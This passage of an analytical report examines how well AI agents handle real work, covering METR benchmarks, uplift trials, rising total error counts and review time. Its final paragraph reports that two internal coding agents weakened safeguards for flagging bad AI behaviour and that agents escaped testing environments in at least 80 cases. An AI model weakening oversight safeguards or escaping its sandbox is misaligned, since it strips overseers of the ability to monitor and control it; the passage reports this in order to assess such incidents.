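Some of the difference from METR's results also comes from the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check, while a real request may depend on a conversation the agent never saw or be impossible as stated. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. Naam's ratios therefore partly measure how messy office requests are. This distinction hardly matters to a customer, whose agent will get those same messy requests.

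### Work that no program can check

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI. The six included the two models that lead the index, but none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. First place on the ECI therefore doesn't mean that a model can take over an employee's work. The ECI could still predict which models do such work better. To find out, we would need to know whether the higher-scoring models came closer to the standard, because a model that narrowly missed it and one that produced nothing usable would both have failed.

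In work described in its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of them useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

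Newer models therefore seem to be improving at work that calls for judgement, but from a lower level than in programming. One likely reason for the gap is that developers can train a model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which is much harder when it takes months to learn whether a research idea was good. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

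OpenAI researchers who use the agents described the same weakness in interviews for the November report, criticising the agents' research judgement and complaining of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Trials in which people use the models

*METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* notes that experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish their work when they used AI in a trial METR ran in 2025. The result is mainly of historical interest because the models were from early 2025. But those models already did well on many programming benchmarks, so the result is still a reason not to infer usefulness from scores.

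After publishing an update on the question in February 2026, METR tried a design that compares one model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

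This design deals with two problems in OpenAI's data. Everyone did the same task, so nobody could save easier tasks for the better model, and random assignment stopped the most skilled people from choosing the newer model. However, the study was a pilot with a single task, and its result was a running time, which a computer can measure. It shows that the newer model helped people work faster, but it does not show how many mistakes they had to fix.

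The same method could measure errors. A law firm could randomly assign its lawyers one of two models for the same research memo, and have reviewers count the false citations without knowing which model each lawyer used. A hospital could do this with discharge summaries, and a newspaper with articles. Reviewers should count the errors both before and after the professional corrects the draft. The first count shows how reliable the model is, and the second shows how many errors would reach a client, patient or reader.

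### Fewer errors per task, more errors in total

A lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures, because people also use the models more. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI and university researchers, reports that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If there were five times as many users, each delegating as many tasks as before, and the failure rate fell by 30%, as it did for OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, there would still be 3.5 times as many failures (5 × 0.7). The failure rate would have to fall by 80% to keep the number of failures the same.

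Someone choosing a model for a particular job needs the rate per task, but a regulator or an insurer may care more about the total, which can rise even while the tool is getting better for every user.

Users are also giving agents longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues report an almost tenfold rise in the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. A failure on such a task wastes more work than a failure on a short one and may be harder to find.

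Many errors do no harm because somebody catches them, but checking takes time. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a researcher worked in mid-August, and 5.7 by October. A researcher who spent all day reviewing would have had about two and a half hours to check each eight hours of agent work in August, and under an hour and a half in October. If the agents make fewer errors but people check their work less closely, the number of uncaught errors could rise or fall.

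News outlets report the most serious failures as individual incidents. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards for flagging bad AI behaviour, and that California has sued the company over at least 80 cases in which agents escaped from testing environments. This count can't show whether newer models are more or less likely to escape than older ones unless we also know the number of runs and what the agents were able to do in each.
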